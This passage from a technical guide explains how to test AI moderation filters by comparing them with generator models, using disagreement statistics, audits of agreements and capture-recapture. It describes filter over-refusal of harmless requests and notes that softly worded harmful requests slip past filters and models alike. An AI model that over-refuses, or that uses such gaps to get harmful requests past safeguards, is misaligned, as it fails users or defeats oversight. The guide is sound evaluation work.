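Herbold and Tunkel found a clear threshold effect in two versions of the naive Bayes algorithm. On a few items, one version gave a score of 0.499 and the other 0.501, so the two versions assigned different classes under the 0.5 threshold.

Moderation filters differ far more. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems for detecting hate speech. Three were dedicated tools from OpenAI, Mistral and Google, and four were general-purpose models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They were tested on 1.3 million English sentences built from templates that combined one of 125 groups of people with a hostile, neutral or positive phrase. On hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's dedicated filter. For 98 of the 125 groups, the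 seven systems' scores had a standard deviation above 0.2, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

OpenAI and Mistral published little about how their filters turn scores into verdicts, so Fasching and Lelkes inferred the thresholds from the results. OpenAI's filter appeared to flag content at about 0.40 and Mistral's at 0.629. If a sentence scored 0.5 on both, OpenAI's filter would flag it and Mistral's would pass it. But giving both filters the same threshold wouldn't make them agree, because they often gave the same sentence very different scores. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's filter and 0.417 on OpenAI's.

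Fasching and Lelkes asked each general-purpose model for both a score and a yes-or-no label, and found that the threshold, the score at which the label changed, depended on the group the sentence was about. For Mistral Large, it was around 0.4 for sentences about Christians and above 0.6 for those containing slurs against Black people. A tester who uses such a model's stated judgement can't assume that one adjustment will correct for its threshold on every subject.

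Other differences came from what each system treats as hate speech. Mistral's filter gave scores above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists, while OpenAI's averaged 0.02. When a sentence combined praise with a racial slur, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's filter between 0.018 and 0.142. Either result could be correct, because one policy might forbid slurs in any context and another might forbid only hostility. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to find out what the models treated as hateful, so the experiment shows how much the systems differ but not which ones made mistakes.

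A tester can check whether policy scope explains a disagreement by giving both systems the same policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared Llama Guard with its parent model, Llama 4, under Bluesky's policy, and also tested Llama Guard under its own list of harms. One set of posts came from verified organisations, and human reviewers had found nothing harmful in it. Llama Guard flagged 15.3% of these posts under its own list and 4.5% under Bluesky's policy, while Llama 4 flagged 2.0% under Bluesky's policy. Most of the false positives that Llama Guard produced beyond Llama 4's on these posts therefore came from the difference in policy scope.

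On randomly chosen posts, sharing the policy helped less. The researchers measured performance with F₁, which combines recall and precision (the share of flags that are correct) and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard's F₁ rose from 0.14 to 0.24, still below Llama 4's 0.44. The comparison is based on only about two dozen harmful posts, because just 2.7% of the random sample broke the rules.

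The remaining gap could mean that Llama Guard is worse at interpreting posts, or that it adapts poorly to a new policy because it was trained on a fixed list of harms. A second filter, Shieldstral, offers some evidence because it was trained to accept different policies. It still flagged 34.2% of the random posts, compared with 9.7% for the general model it is based on, and only 7% of its flags were correct. Inflexible training is therefore unlikely to be the only reason filters do worse on such posts.

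### Misreadings and real disputes on Reddit

Records of human moderation show how faults in a filter differ from disputes about the rules. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities, where volunteers and bots share the work. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same content. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the actions.

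Many of these disputes began with a bot's mistake. In 87% of disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a person last, and in 93% of those a person approved content immediately after a bot had removed it. Some bots only matched banned strings of letters. One removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it matched "tren", a string on a list meant to block discussion of transgender topics. Another removed a comment about body fat because the writer had jokingly called himself a "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms. These are filter faults, since no one who had read the comments would defend removing them.

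The 87% probably overstates how often the bots misjudged content. Moderators sometimes remove a whole discussion while they review it and then restore the comments, which creates a reversal without any error. Cases involving a bot also make up a much smaller share of disputed actions (46%) than of sequences. The 24 communities had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so disputes may be rarer elsewhere.

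Disputes between people were harder to resolve. Alipour and colleagues found that a comment's text predicted the final decision better when people had corrected a bot than when a human decision was undisputed, and worst when people had disagreed with each other. They then gave language models the comment and the community's rules and asked for a verdict. The best model, with 70 billion parameters, had an F₁ averaged over the two verdicts of 0.59 when people had corrected a bot and about 0.51 when people had disagreed with each other, which is little better than guessing.

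This suggests that a verdict is probably a fault if people reverse it without dispute, but may not be if people disagree about it. The subject is also a clue. Trolling accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases with a stated reason but only 5% of undisputed ones, presumably because moderators have to guess the writer's intention. Rules about formatting caused few disputes.

### When the policy does not decide

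Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, used disagreement to test the rules instead of the models. They generated more than 300,000 requests that each bring two worthwhile values into conflict, such as following a user's instructions and being honest with a company's board. They sent the requests to 12 models and scored each reply from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The disagreement on a request x is

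D(x) = max(σ₁, σ₂)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the models' scores on the two values. Two models that score 1 and 4 on one value, and the same on the other, have D = 1.5, which was the threshold for high disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether high disagreement points to problems in the rules by checking the replies of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A majority vote of three language models decided whether each reply passed. All five replies failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. When five quite different replies all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable option. In one case, answering broke a safety rule and refusing broke the instruction to assume that users mean well.

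On 17.9% of the high-disagreement requests, all five replies passed, so models can behave differently without any of them breaking the rules. For example, when a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested legal alternatives and others offered nothing. A test with two labels would record no disagreement there, because every reply was a refusal. It would record a disagreement if some models permissibly answered a request and others permissibly refused it.

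The judges also disagreed about the rules. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of 5,000 replies, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found them in 35.5% and 36.5%. Their agreement, measured with a three-judge version of Cohen's κ, was only 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the reply provided it. o3 accepted the reply because everything in it was true, but Claude rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. The Model Spec required accuracy but didn't make clear whether an omission could violate that requirement.

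Such cases undermine the assumption that every disagreement contains an error. However, Zhang and colleagues wrote the requests to create conflicts, so their percentages do not describe ordinary traffic. The judges also often disagree with each other, so their majority vote may not reliably show which replies broke the rules.

In the same experiment, the filter was clearly at fault in some cases. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet come from the same developer, but only Opus ran behind a classifier meant to block dangerous biology. When Zhang and colleagues looked at biology requests on which the two models differed, they found that Opus had refused many harmless ones, mainly because of the classifier. One user had only asked for a synthetic biology study plan. Comparing similar generators, one with a filter and one without, rules out many other explanations for a difference.

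In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, people directly judged disagreements between Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, two general-purpose models that had applied the same Bluesky policy to the same posts. The models usually chose the same label, and cited similar rules when they did. When they disagreed, they cited different rules. For example, if Gemma labelled a post rude and Qwen labelled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it.

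Two of the researchers independently reviewed each disagreement and decided whether Gemma, Qwen, both or neither had made the better decision. Their agreement was only κ = 0.27, compared with 0.81 when annotators labelled all the posts in the benchmark as safe or unsafe. Choosing between four options is harder than choosing between two, but the gap suggests that model disagreements contain an unusually high share of cases that also divide people.

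Many of these disagreements would disappear in a filter test with two labels. If one model calls a picture "sexual" and the other calls it "porn", both have flagged it. Disputes over whether a post is rude or safe do affect whether it is allowed, and the reviewers agreed on the better decision in those cases only 40% of the time. If the tester forced a single correct answer on these posts, the error count would depend largely on who reviewed them.

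### Which side deserves more trust

If reviewers can check only some of the disagreements, they need some idea of which system is more likely to be right. In BELLS, Mariaccia and colleagues had six general-purpose models simply label each prompt as harmful or benign, and all six scored higher overall than the five specialised filters. The models' scores ranged from 0.926 for GPT-4 to 0.825 for Mistral Large, and the filters' scores ranged from 0.820 for NeMo to 0.646 for Prompt Guard.

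The ranking is weaker evidence for trusting generators than it seems. The difference between Mistral Large and NeMo is far smaller than the margin of error, and NeMo itself uses a general model, GPT-3.5, with a detailed prompt. GPT-4 also helped label the benchmark on which it came first. Mariaccia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the five filters they ranked. The ranking covers the general models' stated judgements, not their refusals.

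Results by category are more useful to a reviewer than the overall ranking. Mariaccia and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 4, which was not in that ranking. In ten of the 11 categories, it caught fewer harmful prompts than any general model. In the other, expert advice, it caught 46.7%, while the best general model caught 30%. A tester could reasonably trust a general model more on chemical weapons and Llama Guard 4 more on unsafe medical or legal advice.

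A later benchmark, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), found no overall advantage for general models in content moderation. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and repeated the content-moderation tests five times to measure random variation. The filter Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of harmful requests, and the best general model, gpt-oss-120b, detected 93.5%. The leading filters and general models detected between 94.3% and 96.1% of harmful replies. None of the differences between the leading filters and the leading general models was statistically significant for either requests or replies.

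BELLS-O is newer and covers many more filters, so it should carry more weight than the BELLS ranking. But Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline requests, which are likely to cause many of the disagreements in a real test. Two systems with similar detection rates can also miss different requests. Of the 1,100 harmful requests, Qwen3Guard missed about 56 and gpt-oss-120b about 72, so the two could have disagreed on anywhere from about 16 to 128 requests. The overall rates wouldn't show which system was right about a particular one.

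To decide which side of a disagreement is wrong, knowing how common harmful requests are can matter more than knowing which system is better. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter and a generator each catch 90% of harmful requests and wrongly reject 5% of harmless ones, with independent errors. The filter rejects and the generator accepts 18 of the harmful requests (200 × 0.9 × 0.1) and about 466 of the harmless ones (9,800 × 0.05 × 0.95). When only one system rejects a request, that system is right less than 4% of the time, even though both are equally accurate.

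If half of the requests were harmful, as in many test sets, a lone objection would be right about 65% of the time. The errors of real systems aren't independent, so the exact figures will differ. But a tester should not assume that the side that is usually right on a benchmark full of harmful prompts is also usually right on ordinary traffic.

### A protocol for adjudication

Overall accuracy can't settle individual cases, so people have to review them. A sound procedure for this has six steps:

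1. **Run the automatic checks.** Repeat each input, confirm that both systems received the same information, and record how far the filter's score is from the threshold.
2. **Hide the verdicts.** Remove the systems' names, labels and scores, put the cases in random order, and mix in some on which the systems agreed. To test an input filter, show reviewers only the request, because a refusal would reveal the generator's judgement. To test an output filter, show them the reply as well.
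3. **Have two people label every case separately.** They choose "allowed", "not allowed" or "unsettled" under the written policy, and name the rule that decided the matter.
4. **Calculate their agreement before they discuss anything.** Report κ separately for disagreements and for the cases mixed in from agreements.
5. **Send split decisions to a third person.** If the policy still supports both verdicts, the case stays "unsettled".
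6. **Reveal the verdicts and assign a cause.** Count a filter error only if the reviewers reached a settled label and the filter's label differs from it.

Reviewers who know which system gave which verdict may defer to the one with the better reputation. Mixing in cases on which the systems agreed keeps reviewers from assuming that every case is controversial, and it also reduces the bias that comes from reviewing only disagreements.

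The "unsettled" label stops the tester from recording a gap in the policy as a fault in the filter. Reviewers could also use it to avoid hard decisions, which is why they have to name a rule. If they choose "unsettled", they should name the conflicting rules or describe what the policy leaves out. The policy's writers can then fix it, and the tester can review the case again under the new version.

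The third reviewer should know the policy well. When one human moderator on Reddit reversed another, the one who made the final decision had been a moderator for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But the study treated the final action as the correct one, so the difference may only show that senior moderators have the authority to make the final decision.

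Suppose the company with the filter for medicines and poisons reviews one case from each of its 70 groups of near-duplicates. Both reviewers choose "allowed" for 26 cases, "not allowed" for 22 and "unsettled" for 6, so they agree on 54 of 70, or 77%. Given how often each reviewer used each label, chance would produce 39% agreement. This gives κ = (0.77 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.63, which is respectable for disputed cases. A third person reviews the 16 cases on which they disagree.

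The third person settles 9 of those, which leaves 13 cases unsettled. Of the 57 settled cases, the filter alone was wrong in 24, the generator alone in 29, and both in 4, which were leaks. The filter therefore made 28 errors. Changing the threshold to one the company would accept corrects 8 of them, and giving the filter the rest of the conversation corrects another 3. The remaining 17 are misreadings that the company can fix only by retraining or replacing the filter. If the tester had blamed the filter for every case, the report would have listed 70 filter errors.

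### Why a related model is a poor referee

Human review is slow, so testers may want to use a third model to break ties between the filter and the generator. The extra vote is informative only if the third model doesn't share the mistakes of either side. For example, a copy of the generator would always give the same judgement as the generator, so testers would count the filter as wrong in every disagreement.

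A referee that only partly resembles the generator can also distort the result. Suppose there are 100 disagreements, and the filter and the generator are each wrong in 50. An unrelated referee that is right 90% of the time would correctly mark the filter wrong in 45 cases and incorrectly in 5, for a total of 50. Now suppose the referee is related to the generator and repeats 40% of its mistakes, but is otherwise just as accurate. It repeats 20 of the generator's 50 mistakes and misjudges 3 of the other 30, so it incorrectly marks the filter wrong 23 times. With the 45 correct cases, the filter now appears to have made 68 errors instead of 50.

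Waibl and colleagues found a sign that a model may be better at detecting harmful prompts when a model from its own family wrote them. In their first run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of harmful prompts, well ahead of every other system, but another Mistral model had written some of the prompts. When they used an unrelated model to paraphrase the 380 model-written prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. They think the small model had recognised patterns typical of its family's writing. If so, a referee from the generator's family might respond to the style of the generator's replies as well as to their content. This was only one model in one early run, and the experiment didn't involve refereeing.

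In the hate-speech comparison, Mistral's dedicated filter and Mistral Large had the two highest average scores of the seven systems, and Fasching and Lelkes suggest that the company's models may share an approach. If Mistral Large were used to settle a dispute over a sentence that Mistral's filter had flagged, its agreement with the filter would be weaker evidence than agreement from an unrelated model.

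Even careful studies can use a judge that is related to the models being judged. In the check against the Model Spec, o3 was one of the three judges and also one of the five models whose replies they judged. It found problems about as often as Gemini did, so it showed no obvious favouritism towards OpenAI's models, but replacing it with a judge from outside OpenAI would have avoided this concern.

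Different developers' models can also make the same mistakes, so choosing a referee from another company isn't enough. The tester should first compare the referee's labels with human labels on a sample of the disagreements, measuring its accuracy separately on the filter's errors and the generator's errors. If the referee is much less accurate on the generator's errors, it will exaggerate the filter's faults, and people should decide the disagreements instead.

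## Estimating a filter's error rate from disagreements

Reviewing only the disagreements misses the errors that the filter and the generator share. If there are many of these, the filter's true error rate is higher than an estimate based on disagreements, and the size of the gap can't be calculated from the disagreements alone.

### The error identity

Suppose that every input has one correct label, either "allowed" or "not allowed". Let b be the share of inputs on which only the filter is wrong, c the share on which only the generator is wrong, and s the share on which both are wrong. The filter's error rate is then e_F = b + s, and the generator's is e_G = c + s. With only two labels, the systems disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is D = b + c. Adding the two error rates gives

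e_F + e_G = b + c + 2s = D + 2s

Each shared error counts towards both systems' totals but never appears in D.

This identity puts limits on the error rates before anyone reviews a case. Because s can't be negative, the two rates add up to at least D. If the filter and the generator disagree on 4% of inputs, at least one of them is wrong on 2% or more. The rates also differ by at most 4 percentage points, because e_F − e_G = b − c, and the absolute value of b − c can't be larger than D. Rates of 1% and 3% fit both limits, and so do rates of 40% and 44%.

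The range narrows if the tester already knows the generator's error rate, e_G, on the same kind of input. The filter's error rate must then lie between |D − e_G| and D + e_G, where D is the rate at which the two disagree. If the generator is wrong on 10% of inputs and disagrees with the filter on 4%, the filter's error rate is between 6% and 14%.

The identity doesn't cover inputs that reviewers can't settle under the policy. The tester can leave these out and report how many there were, or calculate the error rate twice, first counting the filter as right on all of them and then as wrong on all of them.

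### What reviewing every disagreement shows

Suppose a tester runs a filter and a generator on 10,000 inputs from ordinary traffic, and they disagree on 400. Reviewers settle all 400 and find that the filter was wrong on 250 and the generator on 150. The full results look like this:

| | Generator refuses | Generator answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 160 agreements | 230 disagreements: 190 harmless, 40 harmful |
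| Filter passes | 170 disagreements: 60 harmful, 110 harmless | 9,440 agreements |

McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two sets of yes-or-no results on the same items, shows whether the difference between 250 and 150 could be due to chance. If the two systems were equally prone to error, each disagreement would be as likely to be the filter's fault as the generator's, and each side would be wrong about 200 times. The test statistic is

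(250 − 150)² / (250 + 150) = 25

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value of 25 or more less than once in a million. The filter therefore makes more errors than the generator on traffic like this. Shared errors don't affect the test because they add the same amount to both totals.

With fewer cases, the result is often inconclusive. In the review of the filter for medicines and poisons, the filter alone was wrong in 24 groups and the generator alone in 29, for a statistic of only 0.47. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives a real example with a clear result. One safeguard appeared to reduce the rate of harmful replies from 74% to 65%. Of the paired attempts, 43 produced a harmful reply only without the safeguard and 15 only with it, a split that chance would produce about three times in 10,000.

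Testing misses and false positives separately is better, because a company may care much more about one than the other. In the invented batch, the filter alone missed 60 harmful requests and the generator alone missed 40, which gives a statistic of 4, barely above the usual cut-off. For false positives, the counts are 190 and 110, and the statistic is 21. False positives are therefore the main reason the filter did worse.

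The disagreements only put bounds on the filter's error rate. The reviewers found 250 filter errors in 10,000 inputs, so the rate is at least 2.5%. If both systems were wrong on all 9,600 agreements, it would be 98.5%. That figure is implausible, but the 400 disagreements can't rule it out, and McNemar's statistic would still be 25.

### Auditing the agreements

To estimate the missing part, the tester draws a random sample of 500 from the 9,600 agreements and has people review them in the same way as the disagreements. They find 5 shared errors, or 1%. Scaled up to all the agreements, this suggests about 96 shared errors, so the filter's error rate is

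(250 + 96) / 10,000 = 3.46%

or about 3.5% instead of 2.5%. The generator's rate rises from 1.5% to 2.46%. The figures satisfy the identity, since 3.46 + 2.46 = 4.00 + 2 × 0.96.

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. An exact binomial calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 2.32% for the share of agreements that are wrong, or about 31 to 222 inputs. The filter's error rate on this batch is therefore between 2.8% and 4.7%. In an estimate for all traffic, the count of 250 is also subject to sampling error, but its standard error is only about 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.43 from the audit. Reviewing more disagreements would hardly improve the estimate, whereas auditing 2,000 agreements instead of 500 would roughly halve the width of the interval.

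Shared errors affect recall far more than they affect the error rate. From the disagreements and the 160 requests that both systems stopped, the tester knows of 260 harmful requests. The filter flagged 200 of them, an apparent recall of 77%. If all 5 shared errors were leaks, adding the estimated 96 leaks brings the number of harmful requests to 356 and lowers recall to 56%, with an interval of 41% to 69%. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so leaks too few to change the overall error rate much can still be a large share of the harmful requests.

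An audit that finds no errors still puts an upper bound on the filter's error rate. If none of the 500 audited agreements had been wrong, the tester could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of all agreements were wrong. That would mean at most about 58 shared errors and a filter error rate of at most about 3.1%.

A tester can find more leaks with the same effort by sampling some agreements more heavily, as long as the tester weights each error by the number of inputs it represents. Suppose 500 of the 9,440 inputs that both systems allowed mention a drug or a poison. The tester audits 250 of these and finds 35 leaks, then audits 250 of the other 8,940 inputs and finds none. The estimate is 70 leaks, because each leak in the first group represents two inputs. However, the larger group could still contain more than 100 leaks that the audit missed. Sampling by filter score is riskier than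 sampling by subject, because softly worded harmful requests tend to get low scores.

Reviewers' mistakes also matter more in an audit than in a review of disagreements. If 1% of agreements are wrong and reviewers wrongly object to 1% of the correct ones, about half of the errors they report will not be errors. A second person should check the whole sample, or at least a random part of it, because rechecking only the reported errors would remove the false alarms but leave any leaks that the first reviewer overlooked.

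Nearly all of the 500 checks confirm that nothing is wrong, but a language model that makes the same mistakes as the filter and the generator would approve the few errors that the audit is meant to find. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged whether other models' written answers to difficult questions were correct, without access to the right answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

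### Discrepant analysis in medicine

Medical researchers have made the mistake of reviewing only disagreements. In the 1990s, laboratories were evaluating new tests that detected the DNA of chlamydia, a bacterial infection. The established method, growing the bacteria in a culture, almost never gave a false positive but missed many infections. When the new test was positive and the culture negative, the new test might well be right. Researchers therefore used a procedure called discrepant analysis. They retested those samples with a third method and used its results to correct the answer key, but they accepted the results on which the test and the culture agreed without retesting them.

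Alula Hadgu in 1996 and William Miller in 1998 argued that it gives biased estimates of a test's accuracy. An invented study of 1,000 patients shows why:

| Patients | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, new test positive | 56 | 24 |
| Infected, new test negative | 14 | 6 |
| Not infected, new test positive | 0 | 18 |
| Not infected, new test negative | 0 | 882 |

The new test detects 80 of the 100 infections, so its true sensitivity (the medical name for recall) is 80%. Suppose the researchers retest the 42 patients who had a positive new test and a negative culture, using a third method that is always right, and find that 24 are infected. They now know of 94 infections, of which the new test found 80, so they report a sensitivity of 85%. They don't retest the 6 infected patients whom both the new test and the culture missed, so the study counts those patients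 as healthy.

The retest in this example is perfect, so the bias comes entirely from choosing which results to retest. A retest that shares the new test's errors makes the bias worse. If the third method is also a DNA test and repeats half of the new test's 18 false positives, the reported sensitivity rises to 86%, and the test appears to correctly clear 99% of healthy patients instead of 98%.

Reviewing only the disagreements between a filter and a generator has the same flaw. A leak corresponds to an infection that both methods missed, and a tester who assumes that agreements are correct counts the leak as a harmless request. In the invented batch, this made a recall of about 56% look like 77%. Better reviewers would not have helped, because reviewers never saw the leaks.

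Agreements are usually easier to check when testing a filter than in a medical study, where checking one may mean calling a patient back or thawing a sample. The tester usually has the text on file and needs only a reviewer's time.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists have a way to estimate how many animals they have not seen. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish, and 20 of those have marks. If a marked fish is as likely as any other to be in the second catch, then a quarter of all the fish in the lake have marks, and there are about 400. In general,

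N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches and m is the number of fish in both.

A tester can treat the harmful requests that the filter flags as the first catch and those that the generator refuses as the second. Reviewers must first remove the harmless requests from both. In the invented batch, the filter flagged 200 harmful requests and the generator refused 220, and 160 of these were the same requests. The formula gives an estimate of 200 × 220 / 160 = 275 harmful requests in total. The tester already knows of 260, so by this estimate there should be only 15 leaks. The audit's estimate was 96 leaks, with a lower limit of 31.

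The formula underestimates N because it assumes the two catches are independent, meaning that the filter is as likely to flag a harmful request the generator answers as one it refuses. If some fish are good at avoiding every net, the easily caught fish tend to turn up in both catches, which makes m too large and the estimate of N too small. Softly worded harmful requests are like the fish that avoid the nets, because both the filter and the generator tend to miss them.

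Karne's 647 requests provide a test of the method, because all of them are harmful and the true total is therefore known. In the indirect versions, Gemma refused 307. The separate rates for the three source benchmarks imply that Llama Guard 3 flagged 81 of those, plus 14 of the 340 that Gemma answered. The estimate is 95 × 307 / 81, or about 360 requests, barely more than half of the true number. The other three filters that read only the text do better, but all of them lead to an underestimate:

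| Filter | Estimated harmful requests (true number 647) | Estimated leaks | Actual leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 360 | 39 | 326 |
| Qwen3Guard | 470 | 74 | 251 |
| WildGuard | 558 | 93 | 182 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 608 | 113 | 152 |

These estimates come from rounded rates, so they may be off by a few requests.

The estimate becomes less accurate as the filter's errors overlap more with the generator's. Llama Guard 3 caught requests the generator refused 6.4 times as often as those it answered, and its estimate is the furthest from the truth. gpt-oss-safeguard caught both kinds at nearly the same rate, and its estimate is within about 6% of the truth. A tester who knows only which requests each system caught can't measure the overlap, because that requires knowing about the requests both systems missed.

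One common remedy is to divide the population into groups whose members are about equally easy to catch, make a separate estimate for each group and add them up. Grouping by Karne's three source benchmarks only raises the estimate for Llama Guard 3 from 360 to 361. Each benchmark contains some requests that are easy to recognise and some that are hard, so the errors still overlap within it. Grouping by how directly a request states its aim might work better, but people would have to judge the directness of requests that neither system had caught.

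A third system can also help by letting a statistician estimate how strongly each pair's catches overlap, but they must still make an assumption about requests that all three tend to miss. If all three miss the same softly worded requests, the estimated error rate will still be too low.

Capture-recapture still gives a useful lower limit when the errors overlap in this way. Its estimate of 39 leaks for Llama Guard 3 is far below the actual 326, but closer than the zero a tester gets by assuming that every agreement is correct. For the same reason, the matching estimate of the filter's recall, 81/307 or 26%, is an upper limit, and the actual recall was 15%.

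### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers studied shared errors long before language models had filters. In two early experiments, researchers used two versions of a program as pseudo-oracles for each other. They accepted any output on which the versions agreed, so they could not have noticed an error that both versions made.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they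 had tested much more thoroughly.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst gave the right result more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more should have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Working at different universities did not keep the students from sharing faults. In the preliminary analysis, every fault that programs had in common involved students from both universities. Knight and Leveson say the specification was not to blame. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can form an angle of either 180 degrees or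 zero, depending on whether the angle is measured at the middle point or an outer one. The researchers suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. Testing may also remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the common ones.

Knight and Leveson tested one small application, programmed mostly by students with little professional experience, and did not claim that the result would hold for all programs. But shared failures are harder to detect in a filter and a generator than in these programs. Each program produced 241 results for every input, so two programs could fail on the same input in different ways, and a comparison would reveal it. When there are only two labels, a filter and a generator that are both wrong always give the same label, so a comparison can't reveal the error.

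*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a study with Susan Brilliant of what the experiment means for testing. Two programs seldom failed on exactly the same set of inputs. More often, their faults made both programs fail on some inputs and only one fail on others. This is encouraging for finding faults, because a fault hidden on one input may show up as a disagreement on another. It doesn't help with counting errors, since a count of disagreements still leaves out the shared failures.

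Brilliant and Knight also point out that the overlap becomes relatively more important as testing goes on. At the start, it is reasonable to assume that two versions are more likely to disagree than to fail identically. As engineers fix the faults that cause disagreements, a growing share of the remaining faults are common to both versions. In the extreme case, the versions never disagree but still fail together. If the company in the invented example corrected both systems on all 400 disagreements without affecting the other inputs, D would fall from 4% to zero, but the filter would still be wrong on about 1% of the batch.

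### Shared errors in language models

Goel and colleagues offer a way to measure overlap that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% without having anything in common. The measure, known as error consistency, has the same form as Cohen's κ:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

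Here c_obs is the share of inputs on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. A value of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance.

In the invented batch, the filter and the generator agreed on 96% of inputs. They would have agreed on 94.25% if their errors were independent, so k = 0.0175 / 0.0575, or 0.30. Although this value is modest, the two systems shared far more errors than independence would predict. The expected number is about 9 in 10,000 inputs (0.0346 × 0.0246 × 10,000), but the audit suggests 96. With two labels, the observed agreement c_obs is 1 − D, which can be calculated without an answer key. However, the expected agreement c_exp depends on how accurate each system is, so disagreements alone are not enough to calculate k.

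Goel and colleagues extended this measure to account for different wrong answers and the probabilities that models assign to each answer. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, reached the same conclusion from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

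Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, matched more often. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and design. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two wrong moderation verdicts always match if the only options are allow and block, so a tester instead needs to know how often both filters are wrong. The agreement figures from the leaderboards don't show this. The questions also tested knowledge rather than judgements about harm, and newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies. The studies are still relevant because they show that separately developed models did not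 make independent mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also studied what happens when one model's answers serve as the answer key for another. The judge made less accurate models look better than they were, because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake. It made more accurate models look worse. The error identity shows how this works for two labels. A tester who treats the generator as always right will report D as the filter's error rate. The difference from the true rate is

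D − e_F = (b + c) − (b + s) = c − s

D underestimates the filter's error rate if the filter and generator share more errors than the generator makes alone, and overestimates it if they share fewer. In the invented batch, the generator alone is wrong on 1.5% of inputs and both are wrong on about 1%, so D is 4.0% although the filter's error rate is 3.5%. A more accurate generator doesn't necessarily make D a better estimate. If a new generator avoids the errors the old one made alone but still makes the shared ones, D falls to 2.5% while the filter's error rate stays at 3.5%.

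### Shared errors among safeguards

There is less evidence about safeguards. Karne compared all 21 pairs of seven filters and found that in 15 pairs, both filters missed the same requests more often than they would if their errors were independent. This held even though some filters read only text and others read the generator's activations.

The overlap limits how much a second filter can add. With each filter at its usual threshold, the best pair reduced the number of leaks from 153 to 108 among the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording. But two filters also block more harmless prompts than one. When Karne let gpt-oss-safeguard alone block as many harmless prompts as the pair did, it let through 116 requests, only slightly more than the pair. When all seven filters together could block only 1% of ordinary prompts, they let through 184 requests, more than the best single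 filter did.

The errors of two systems can overlap because the systems have a weakness in common or because some inputs are hard for any system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tried to separate these explanations. It starts from a formula for how often two safeguards fail together on the same input:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are their failure rates and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If ρ is zero, the tester can simply multiply the two rates. For the filter and generator in the invented batch, ρ is only about 0.31, yet this is enough to raise the shared errors from 9 inputs to 96. When failures are rare, a moderate correlation can produce most of the leaks.

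The researchers tested seven safeguards around two small open models with adversarial versions of 100 harmful requests. For most pairs of safeguards, a request's success against one correlated substantially with its success against the other. One safeguard, a guard model, blocked almost everything. Among the other six, the 15 pairs had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65 on the first model.

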